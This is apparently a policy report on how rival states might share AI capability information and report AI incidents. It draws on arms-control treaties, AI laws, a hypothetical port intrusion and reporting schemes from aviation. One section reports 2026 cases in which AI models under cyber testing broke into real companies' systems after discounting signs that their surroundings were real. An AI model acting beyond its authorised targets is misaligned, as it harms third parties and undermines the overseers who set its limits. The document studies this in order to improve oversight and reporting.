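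Rivals find it hard to organise even a simulation when trust is low. Academics and former officials can sometimes meet when serving officials can't, which is known as Track 2 diplomacy. UNIDIR (2026) cites a dialogue on AI and security between Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington as an example of good practice. The participants can test ideas without committing their governments, so neither government has to act on what they agree.

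**Test results** reveal very little about a commercial model, since anyone with access can test it. Hickey therefore sees little risk in sharing them, unless they expose a catastrophic vulnerability. They are also the easiest results to check. In the port case, if A had published its developer's findings after its own ports had repaired their systems, B could have confirmed them by buying the coding agent and trying it on a copy of B's crane controls.

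Test results for military models reveal far more. Hickey gives the example of a model that can detect the movements of a mobile nuclear launcher. If the model's owner published its test score, a rival state would learn that its launchers were no longer well hidden. The rival would probably start hiding them better, and it might also fear a first strike.

### A digital version of Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. The treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be and allowed all members to obtain copies, so each host knew roughly what its visitors would see. Hickey proposes a Digital Treaty on Open Skies, under which states would test each other's foundation models.

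A host state could keep the model on its own machines, so that visiting testers saw its answers but not its weights. The visitors could still learn a lot, because a skilled tester may find an ability that the owner missed. Their questions would also show the host which attacks they feared, for example if they spent two days asking about water-treatment plants.

The biggest difficulty is that the host of a digital test could supply a model that its army has never used, or train the real one to fail, whereas a photograph of an airfield shows the actual airfield. Visitors could compare a commercial model's answers with those of the version on public sale, but they would have nothing to compare a secret model's answers with.

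A neutral tester might ease the trade-off by telling the visiting state only whether the model had passed. Coe and Vaynman note that a third-party monitor could in principle remove the problem, but both sides would have to trust it to report cheating and keep out spies. The CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq, which shows why a government might refuse. A tester who examined two rivals' most capable models would also be a very attractive target for every other intelligence service.

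The original treaty is not an encouraging precedent for lasting cooperation. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists it with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty among the agreements that stabilised East–West competition but that governments have since abandoned.

### What on-site inspection did under the INF Treaty

The history of the INF Treaty shows how negotiators can change the trade-off between disclosure and secrecy. The missiles it covered were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites couldn't reliably count them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar in American factories,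 and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for access to only one production facility. It also designed a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the sensor was necessary because the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from the outside. The two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, which inspectors could distinguish by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

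Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals' objections to inspection were more about hiding waste and incompetence than protecting military strength. The Americans knew the Soviet Union could still conceal some violations. Both governments signed anyway, because the inspections revealed enough to deter serious cheating and gave away much less than the earlier plan would have.

AI has no equivalent of the neutron sensor, because no existing measurement shows whether a model was built for a banned purpose while revealing nothing else about it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical readings that trained experts can check against agreed standards, but research into the inner workings of AI models has not produced evidence that experts would accept in the same way. Hickey thinks states might one day inspect each other's data centres but says the idea needs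 more work before anyone can judge it.

The treaty's negotiators made progress once they stopped asking for general access and looked for the narrowest observation that would answer their question. The same approach could work for AI. A narrow question might be whether a particular military network has any connection to the public internet, and an inspector could learn a good deal about that by examining the cables, without seeing the model.

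### The case for secrecy

Governments have sound reasons to keep some capabilities secret. One is that disclosure can speed up a rival's programme. A laboratory that doesn't know whether a task is possible has to spread its money over several approaches, and a published success may show it which to pursue, even if the design doesn't leak. If a state announced that its model could find submarines from satellite pictures, other navies would know which pictures to collect and which weakness to fix in their own submarines.

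Disclosing a capability can defeat the purpose of having it, because a rival can then take effective countermeasures. Coe and Vaynman cite earlier research showing that a state may hide its strength for this reason, even when revealing it might avert a war. Shoker and colleagues warn that if better sensors made submarines too easy to find, nuclear submarines could lose their value as a force that survives a first strike. A government that learned of such sensors from a rival's disclosure is unlikely to be reassured.

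Ambiguity can also deter by hiding weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because, as the Admiralty wrote in 1932, some of its stocks had fallen dangerously low and were tolerable only while other countries didn't know. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised under the Treaty of Locarno to help protect France from German attack, and its ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if inspections revealed the shortages. Today, an armed force whose AI works badly has a similar motive to keep its test scores secret.

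Leaving rivals unsure about a state's capabilities can also be dangerous, as it was for Iraq. Many commentators have argued that Saddam Hussein refused full inspections so that Iran would go on fearing weapons he no longer had. Coe and Vaynman prefer research that finds no evidence for this motive and plenty of evidence that he was concerned about his personal safety. Whichever explanation is right, his silence didn't protect him, because the United States assumed the worst and invaded in 2003.

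States have the strongest reason to keep secret what a military model can do in battle and where it runs. They have little reason to hide the capabilities of a commercial model that a rival can rent. The case for hiding rules and safeguards is also fairly weak, since a rival gains little by knowing that a navy forbids its AI agents to access foreign networks. Chinese officers may disagree. Researchers quoted by Shoker and colleagues said that China's armed forces see transparency as a disadvantage, which is understandable for a side that thinks it has more weaknesses to hide.

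In the port case, A could have sent B a short notice before the exercise. A could have stated that the navy's copy of the agent had no outside connection, that the public version had shown it could break into control systems, and that commercial users had no authority to use it against foreign networks. A could have left out the address of the data centre and any details of the navy's software. B couldn't have confirmed that the navy's copy was isolated, but at 04:00 its analyst would have had a reason to consider a commercial accident and could have included that possibility in the report to the minister.

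### What states have agreed to

Existing agreements stay near the bottom of the ranking, and none requires a state to tell a rival what its AI can do.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia joined. Endorsers promise to release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out, but each government decides what is appropriate, and the information concerns its procedures rather than what its systems can do.

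The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed the text from the first summit, in 2023. The United States endorsed the second text, in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the third, from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain.

Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported 35 signatories when the third REAIM summit closed. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the number at 40 of the 85 states that attended. The Spanish foreign ministry's list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45, still fewer than signed either earlier text. It includes three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan.

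The 2026 text, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, is the most specific of the three about openness between states. It invites states to share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review, to hold table-top exercises, and to explore visits to facilities or centres of excellence. These measures are all voluntary, and information-sharing and visits must also be "consistent with national security", which would allow a government to refuse any particular request. The list does not include sharing test results or giving access to models.

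RSIS notes that the text also leaves out a permanent forum for dialogue, which the summits' own expert commission had recommended. RSIS suggests that states were wary of the cost of another standing body. Without such a forum, a government that received a worrying policy statement would have no regular meeting at which to ask about it.

The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/58, of 1 December 2025, has far wider support. It passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, along with Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The resolution followed a report by the Secretary-General, who had received views from only 31 member states and encouraged governments to develop transparency measures region by region, as Bruun and colleagues describe.

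According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution's operative part called only for informal exchanges in Geneva and a factual summary afterwards. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first of their kind under UN auspices. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an assessment published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes them as a possible route to a permanent forum but warns that the great powers were reluctant to make rules together.

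Bruun and colleagues note that the UN's new 40-member scientific panel on AI could have examined, with some authority, models shared by civilian and military users, but its mandate covers only non-military uses.

| Text | United States | China | Commitment to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Leads it | Outside | "Appropriate" information on how states carry it out; not binding |
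| REAIM, 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No duty |
| REAIM, 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No duty |
| REAIM, 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Voluntary sharing of policies, exercises and visits |
| UN resolution 80/58, 2025 | Voted against | Neither opposed nor abstained | No duty; three days of talks |

The 2026 REAIM text goes furthest because it includes exercises and visits, from which a rival can learn things it couldn't learn from a policy document. But the United States and China, whose companies make the most capable models, have not endorsed it.

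## Deciding what counts as an incident and who must report it

None of these texts would oblige A to tell B that a commercial agent had broken into B's port. A's government could not have warned B on the night of the port case anyway, because the developer had not told it about the break-in. Before any government can pass on a warning, a domestic reporting scheme has to specify which events must be reported and who must report them. Several schemes now exist, but they were mostly designed for faulty civilian products or mass-casualty disasters.

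### Five sets of rules

The broadest definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) counts any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. It calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard", which covers most near misses. A follow-up in 2025 listed 29 items a report could contain, seven of them mandatory. This voluntary framework helps governments compare reports but doesn't require anyone to write one.

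The European Union's AI Act is binding but covers only "serious incidents". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are narrower, because they apply to developers of the most advanced models and focus on catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single event causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

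| Rules | What counts | When, and to whom | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Harm to people, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; "hazards" are a separate category | No deadline and no set recipient | No exemption, but no duty either |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure, to a national authority. For the most powerful general models, "without undue delay" to the EU's AI Office | Excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
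| California SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, to the state's emergency services office; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's list | 72 hours, to the state | The duty falls on developers, not armed forces |
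| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to the other two states | To the state, under a similar scheme | The duty falls on developers, not armed forces |

None of the deadlines starts when the event happens. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that one occurred. A developer that never learns of a failure therefore never has to report it. This matters far more for a copy on an armed force's closed network than for a model that runs on the developer's own servers.

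### Events that fall between the rules

Suppose an air force runs a commercial model on a closed network, and the model labels a convoy of lorries as missile launchers. If a pilot notices the mistake in time, no law in the table requires a report. If the pilot attacks and civilians die, the EU's rules still don't apply, because the system was used only for military purposes. In the United States, the state laws place the reporting duty on the developer, who may not know that the strike took place.

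The EU exclusion depends on how the customer uses the system, so it can cover one copy of a model and not another. A fault that appears in the air force's copy may well exist in the version that hospitals use. No rule in the table requires the air force to report the fault to the developer, so the hospitals may not know to protect themselves against it.

The opposite case is a purely civilian event that another government could mistake for a military one. In the port case, the agent stopped every crane in a foreign harbour but injured nobody, which is far below California's threshold. Under the EU's definition, lawyers could argue about whether a few hours without cranes is a "serious and irreversible" disruption. Yet the intrusion brought two navies close to fighting. These laws classify events by how much damage they did, which makes sense for protecting the public, but the risk of escalation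 depends on how an event looks to a government that can't see its cause.

### What American forces have to record

American forces already investigate many failures. They classify accidents by the cost of the damage and the severity of the injuries, and they have separate procedures for suspected breaches of the law of war. Defence contractors must report cyber incidents that affect sensitive military information within 72 hours. These procedures sort events by outcome, so an AI failure may be recorded as an aircraft accident, a network intrusion or a civilian death, and a failure with no visible outcome may not be recorded at all. To find out how often one model had failed across the army, navy and air force, an analyst would have to search several sets of records kept for other purposes.

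The office that might have connected them is short of staff. The Pentagon chose it in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI, and by February 2026 it had filled three of its ten posts, according to a Government Accountability Office audit covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Congress has considered a dedicated programme. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the text that a subcommittee published in May 2026, would create one central system for AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. It covers an event in which an AI system:

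- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- substantially degrades the performance of a mission, in real use or a realistic test; or
- behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last item covers near misses, which the state laws mostly leave out, so the mislabelled convoy would count as an incident whether or not the pilot attacked. The second would cover a model that exceeded its orders without hurting anyone. Both are improvements if the concern is escalation.

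An official would sort each report by whether it needed a response from the whole department, one programme or a local unit. For the most serious group, the department would need a written correction plan and would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system. The programme would also need a way to share logs and model data quickly. Reports must be "prompt", but the text does not specify a number of hours. The only recipients it names outside the department are the congressional defence committees, which would get an annual report from 2027 to 2031. It has no procedure for telling a civilian agency or another government.

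*New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the programme as the first of its kind and some of its details as vague. The programme was only a proposal. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved its version of the whole bill in early June. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House passed the bill in July by 216 votes to 212.

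The bill was still not law on 8 December 2026, when the House committee released what it called the final version (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers had released versions.

The May wording of Section 1501 may not have survived. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the December text, keeps several of the same subcommittee's ideas but changes others. For example, a section on research budgets provided for "review and certification" in May, but by December its title mentioned only "review and guidance". A similar change to the incident programme could turn a duty into advice. The place to check is Title XV, which held the programme in May.

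### Making suppliers report

On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that covers the companies. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would put a reporting clause into the contract of every company that supplies a frontier model to the department. Companies would have 72 hours to report stolen model weights, foreign attempts to obtain their secrets, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, unauthorised autonomous action and a marked increase in the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

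That last category combines an incident report with a capability report. Under such a clause, the developer in the port case would have had a week to tell the defence ministry what its tests had found, and would have known whom to call.

The Senate bill lists seven groups of recipients, including the NSA's AI security centre and US Cyber Command, and requires notice to Congress within a week. Most of the named recipients are military, and the Secretary of Defense would decide which other agencies to notify, so a civilian cyber agency might learn of a dangerous flaw late or not at all.

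The bill would also require adequate logs before the department used AI for its riskiest purposes, such as choosing targets. This requirement may be more useful than any deadline, because investigators can't reconstruct a decision without records.

Congress is considering other proposals. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a bill, with some support in both parties, that would create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. On the civilian side, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would set up a voluntary scheme and a national database at NIST, the government's standards agency. If all of these passed, a company whose model served civilian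 and military customers could owe reports on one fault to two federal departments and three states, each with its own definition and deadline. A single form with a shared list of recipients would avoid much of the duplicated work.

The fiscal 2026 defence act already provides one way to set requirements through contracts. According to Lawfare, it orders security standards for the defence department's AI that will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts. However, these standards deal with protecting systems from attack, and a secure model can still make errors, such as mistaking a lorry for a launcher.

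### Why a supplier may not see its own model fail

When a developer runs a model on its own servers, its staff can usually look up what a customer asked and what the model answered. If an armed force runs its own copy on a classified network, the questions, the documents the model read and its answers stay on that network, and most of the developer's employees lack the security clearance to read them. If the model fails, the developer may hear about it late, in very general terms, or never.

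Even a willing armed force will find it hard to help investigate a failure. It has the evidence, but the developer has most of the knowledge needed to interpret it. The input that caused the failure may be secret, such as a spy satellite picture, so outside engineers can't reproduce the problem. The armed force may also have retrained the model or connected it to other software, in which case neither side knows at first whose work was at fault.

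There are two practical ways round this. The developer can keep a few engineers with security clearance who may examine the logs on site. Alternatively, military staff can look for an unclassified input that triggers the same mistake, such as a commercial photograph of lorries in a desert, and send it to the developer. The second method also lets the developer test its civilian version, but it will fail when the problem depends on features found only in the classified data.

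A permanent connection through which the supplier could monitor the model would be simpler, but buyers don't seem to want one, judging by an exercise UNIDIR ran with officials and outside experts from five regions.

### UNIDIR's exercise on buying AI and responding to failures

The exercise, described in Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, was part of five regional consultations held in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. State delegations and participants from outside government played officials of a country in an escalating conflict. They had two months to buy three AI systems: electronic warfare equipment to disrupt the enemy's signals, a swarm of stealthy surveillance craft, and software to help commanders make decisions, including on the use of force.

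UNIDIR gave participants ten possible safeguards, and each person voted for the three they considered most important for each system. Because attendance varied by region, Afina reports each region's votes as percentages of that region's total.

| System | Safeguards that drew the most support across regions |
|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Full information on training and testing before deployment; control of maintenance; a supplier's duty to keep the system reliable |
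| Surveillance swarm | Reliability; regular performance reviews; full information before deployment |
| Decision support | Regular legal reviews; full information before deployment; reliability |

Few participants voted to let the supplier monitor systems in use for any of the three. Independent audits also drew few votes, although European and North American participants were fairly open to them. Many participants wanted to take over maintenance completely after the sale, and most of these admitted that their countries lacked the people and equipment to do it. A state in that position would keep the supplier out of the system and be unable to diagnose a failure itself.

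In the second part, participants reviewed events after an AI system was deployed. At first it worked exactly as instructed but had unintended consequences, and later it malfunctioned. The Geneva meeting skipped this part for lack of time, so the findings on incident response leave out Europe and North America, where many of the suppliers are based.

Participants wanted clear procedures in place before an incident. They would suspend the system at once and send in a specialist unit to find out whether the cause was a fault, outside interference or a human decision. They also wanted contracts to settle what the supplier owed, since a poorer country might otherwise have no legal way to pursue a foreign company. They stressed the need to talk to affected neighbours and allies to restore trust, and thought some incidents could serve as case studies for the international community.

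The exercise was a structured discussion, so it didn't test whether participants could reach the right official in the middle of the night. Afina says that the votes indicate priorities and do not represent regional positions. Each participant had only three votes, so a low count doesn't mean that people thought a safeguard worthless. The exercise does show that officials from very different countries will plan for a system that works as designed and still causes harm. Most of the laws above would be clearer if their drafters had started from that case.

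### What to settle before signing a contract

Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, approaches the problem from the buyer's side. Her brief, which grew out of remarks at the UN exchanges in Geneva in June, argues that most states will buy or license military AI, and may import dependence on a foreign company along with it. An annex sets out five questions to answer before signing. They are not drafted clauses, but a lawyer could turn each into one:

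1. Who controls updates and remote access?
2. Which foreign laws or government orders bind the provider?
3. Can the state audit and test the system, and what logs will it receive?
4. Who reports an incident, who investigates it, and who can suspend the system?
5. Can the state leave the contract without losing an essential capability?

The fourth question bears most directly on incident reporting. A clause addressing it would need to name a contact on each side who is on duty at all hours, say how soon each side must tell the other about a suspected fault, and require both to preserve their logs. It should also cover faults that the supplier finds in its civilian version. The first question affects the fourth, because a supplier with no remote access can't report what happens on the network, so the duty to report has to fall on whoever holds the records.

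Argüello also wants states to have channels for telling each other about serious failures, near misses and "ambiguous events". Including ambiguous events is useful because if states wait for proof of an AI fault before reporting, the report will come too late for a government that is already deciding how to respond.

### The 2026 test intrusions

Two events from 2026 show how the definitions work in practice. In the first, AI models that companies were testing for cyber skills got into the systems of real organisations. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such cases involving Claude models. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted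 signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) reported that Google had confirmed one too.

These are dates of disclosure. A good report form also records when the incident happened and when somebody noticed it, because the disclosure date alone can't show where a delay occurred. A long gap between the event and its discovery points to poor monitoring, while a long gap between discovery and disclosure suggests hesitation or slow legal review. These problems need different remedies.

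The intrusions would count as incidents in the sense used here, because the models were authorised to act only against simulated targets. Under the OECD's definition, they would be incidents if they caused harm and hazards if they could have. They would probably not be reportable under California's law, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law's clause on deceiving the developer would not apply either, if Anthropic's finding about concealment is right. The second item of the House's military definition would cover this behaviour, but only if the system belonged to the Pentagon.

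So a company could have kept quiet about the kind of event that starts the port case without breaking the best-known American laws on the subject. Encouragingly, the companies did disclose, but a victim abroad would have had to depend on their goodwill and speed.

The cases also make it harder to say who should report. The victim knows that someone broke in but may not know who. The developer can recognise its own model, but a contractor may be running the test. A sensible rule would require whoever first has evidence to tell the developer and the government at the same time.

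### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Iranian officials said it killed more than 100 people, most of them children. In March, The New York Times reported that a preliminary American military inquiry had found US forces responsible, and that the planners had used outdated targeting data from when the building was part of the naval base next door.

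The use of Claude in Maven during the war led to speculation that AI had chosen the school. No one has publicly established that Maven, Claude or any other model proposed, checked or ranked the target, but public information doesn't rule out that an AI tool handled the data before the strike. A military's use of a system in a campaign is weak evidence about the system's role in any one strike, and old data can mislead a human planner even when no software is involved.

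This uncertainty exposes a flaw in definitions that depend on cause. The House text covers an event in which an AI system "causes" unintended harm. If a model had passed on the old record without flagging it, some investigators would blame the model and others the people who maintained the database. An officer who preferred not to file an AI report could honestly blame the maintainers. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" would cover more cases, but investigators could still disagree in the same way.

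A better trigger for reporting would be an AI system's involvement, whether or not it caused the harm. Whenever a military operation causes serious unintended harm, the first report could state whether an AI system handled any of the information behind the decision, answering "yes", "no" or "not yet known". The investigation would then look into the cause. For Minab, this would have produced an early official answer on whether AI was involved, which outsiders are still asking. It would also have protected the developer if the answer was no.

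### Which reports to pass to another government

A broad definition will bring in a lot of reports, most of which concern nobody abroad. An official deciding whether to warn another government could work through three questions:

1. Did the event affect people, networks, territory or forces outside the country, or could it still do so?
2. Could the other government reasonably take it for a deliberate hostile act? The warning signs are a sensitive target, a tool that the reporting state's armed forces also use, and political or military tension at the time.
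3. What does the other government need in order to rule that out, and which details can the notice omit?

The second question is how the event looks to the rival country, which the official can answer without a full account of the cause. The official needs to know what the rival can see, and should be able to consult someone who studies that country.

How cautious to be depends partly on the numbers. Suppose a government receives 1,000 incident reports a year, of which 40 have effects abroad and 5 could be taken for an attack. Screening a report takes 15 minutes, and checking, clearing and sending a notice takes ten hours. These figures are invented, as are the guesses about how well officials judge each case.

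| Rule for sending a notice | Notices a year | Dangerous cases missed | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send every report | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Any effect abroad | 40 | 0 | 650 |
| Could possibly be taken for an attack | 15 | 0 | 400 |
| Would probably be taken for an attack | 6 | 1 | 310 |
| Serious damage already confirmed | 2 | 3 | 270 |

Sending everything takes about six full-time staff, which a large country could afford. The bigger problem is for the recipient, who would get roughly three notices a day but a dangerous case only about once every ten weeks. Readers soon stop paying attention to notices that so rarely report danger. The sender would also reveal in detail how its AI systems fail.

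The strictest rule does worst, though it is the one that would most tempt a cautious lawyer. It saves 130 hours compared with the middle rule but misses three of the five dangerous cases, because damage often takes longer to confirm than a rival takes to react. Moving from "probably" to "possibly" adds 90 hours of work a year and catches one more case, which might be the port. Two people could do that extra work in little over a week.

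The real numbers could differ a lot. If officials were poor at imagining the other side's view, the middle rule would miss cases too, and sending all 40 would be safer, though it would take an extra 250 hours. A new scheme might start with the broader rule and narrow it after a year, once both governments had seen which notices they used.

In the port case, A's government could have seen all the warning signs before an investigation had established how the agent got in. Suppose a rule had required the employee who dismissed the monitoring alert at 04:00 to look up the network the agent was connected to, and to telephone a government duty officer if the network was foreign and the customer had no evident right to be there. The answer to the first question would have been yes. On the second, the duty officer would have seen a port that fuels B's fleet, an agent that A's navy also used, and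 a naval exercise 150 kilometres away.

The notice could have said that a commercial customer's software had entered the port's network without permission and that the company was shutting it down. It could have left out the customer's name, the flaw and everything about the navy's own copy. There would have been little time to send it before B's minister read the AI tool's assessment at 05:00. But even a notice at 06:30 would have reached B before its foreign ministry summoned the ambassador, and A's defence ministry could have offered an explanation instead of a denial.

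No written report under the laws in the table would have come in time. B's cabinet ordered its cyberattack eight hours after the agent broke in, while New York allows three days for a report and California normally allows 15. Those periods are reasonable for a careful written account, but events with possible effects abroad should first be reported by telephone, within about an hour of being suspected.

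### Whether people will report if they fear blame

The filter can only pass on incidents that somebody has reported. If half of all incidents went unreported, the example would have 10 dangerous cases instead of 5, and even the best rule in the table would miss the 5 unreported ones. The developer in the port case kept quiet on its lawyers' advice. An officer whose unit made a mistake and an engineer who wrote the faulty instructions have similar reasons to keep quiet.

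Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

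The American aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over handling the reports. NASA's staff remove names and identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme began with about 400 reports a month and has received well over a million in total.

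That growth doesn't prove that confidentiality was the reason, because air traffic also grew and reports became easier to file. The evidence from Denmark is clearer. In 2001 it gave aviation staff who reported mistakes legal protection from punishment and kept their names confidential. Reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to nearly 1,000 in the first year. Flying in Denmark can't have become that much more dangerous in a year, so most of the increase must have come from events that controllers previously wouldn't have reported.

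Armed forces use a similar method even for fatal accidents. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two inquiries. A safety board investigates the cause to prevent another crash, and it can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline or sue them. A separate board gathers evidence for legal purposes and publishes its findings. American courts have upheld the secrecy of the safety statements, including in the 1963 case Machin v. Zuckert. A manufacturer's engineers can take part under the same protection. An AI supplier would need similar protection before it spoke frankly about a failure on a classified network.

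The House text borrows from these schemes. It calls for "non-punitive reporting" and would protect service members, civilian staff and contractors at every level from retaliation for reporting in good faith. California's law exempts incident reports from public records requests, which protects secrets but doesn't bar the state from using a developer's report against that developer.

The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot who reports a near miss may be preventing his own death, whereas an AI company that reports an incident mostly protects other people and risks losing sales. Pilots are also individuals with licences, and a company might treat immunity as permission to be careless. A reasonable rule would protect the person who reports and the content of the report, but leave the company liable for harm that investigators can prove from other evidence. The protection should also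 lapse if the company delays reporting, as it does for American pilots after ten days.

Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often incidents happen. A company that reports 50 may be more honest than one that reports 5. Officials who rank suppliers by the number of incidents they report would encourage all of them to report fewer, and a government that judged a rival by the number of notices it received would make the same mistake.

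## Setting up an incident channel between rival states

If the developer had telephoned A's government soon after 04:00, an official there would have had information to pass to B, but would still have needed to know which office to call. Whoever answered would have needed to know what to do next. An incident channel settles both in advance. Rival states have already made similar arrangements for nuclear weapons, warships and reactors.

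### What earlier agreements required

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Each side had to notify the other if its warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, and announce any missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction. Urgent messages would normally go over the hotline set up in 1963.

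A further clause let either side offer or request information about any other unexplained nuclear incident. A government may notice something alarming before the government responsible for it does, so allowing it to ask can start the conversation sooner than requiring the other government to report.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 covered much more common events. For years, American and Soviet warships had shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and pointed guns at each other. The two navies agreed to stop simulating attacks, to keep surveillance ships at a safe distance and to use a shared set of signals. They also agreed to broadcast a warning, usually three to five days ahead, of any activity on the high seas that might endanger ships or aircraft. After a collision they exchanged information through naval attachés, and officers from both navies met every year to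 review what had gone wrong. The 2021 CNAS report refers to the agreement's "perceived success", and the qualifier is fair because nobody can know how many clashes the agreement prevented.

The third model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion on 26 April 1986. Soviet officials had still not told neighbouring countries about the explosion when workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Under the convention, if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

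The state reporting an accident must first give its time, place and nature, then add the cause, the likely course of events and any protective measures as it learns them. Each state must also name a contact point that others can reach at any hour.

The duty covers listed facilities and activities, such as reactors, fuel plants and waste stores. Nuclear weapons are not listed, but states "may" give notice of accidents involving them, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said that they would. The list includes any reactor "wherever located", which is broad enough to cover a warship's reactor. Whether a state must notify therefore depends on the type of equipment and the danger abroad, not simply on whether the owner is a civilian.

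The US and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up annual meetings and working groups on safety at sea, but it did not set rules for ships or create an emergency line. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan in April 2001, China held the American crew for 11 days while diplomats argued. The two countries did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until that September. They added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued.

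| Agreement | What prompts a message | Duty or choice | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | A possible detonation, an unexplained warning signal or a planned launch | Duty; either side may also ask about other unexplained nuclear incidents | The owner tries to make the weapon harmless |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | A collision or other incident, or a dangerous activity planned at sea | Duty | Exchange through attachés; annual review |
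| Early notification, 1986 | A radioactive release that may cross a border | Duty for reactors and other listed sources; choice for weapons | Updates, and prompt replies to questions |
| Maritime consultations, 1998 | The calendar, or a request for a special meeting | No duty to notify | Discussion |

### Which model suits shared AI

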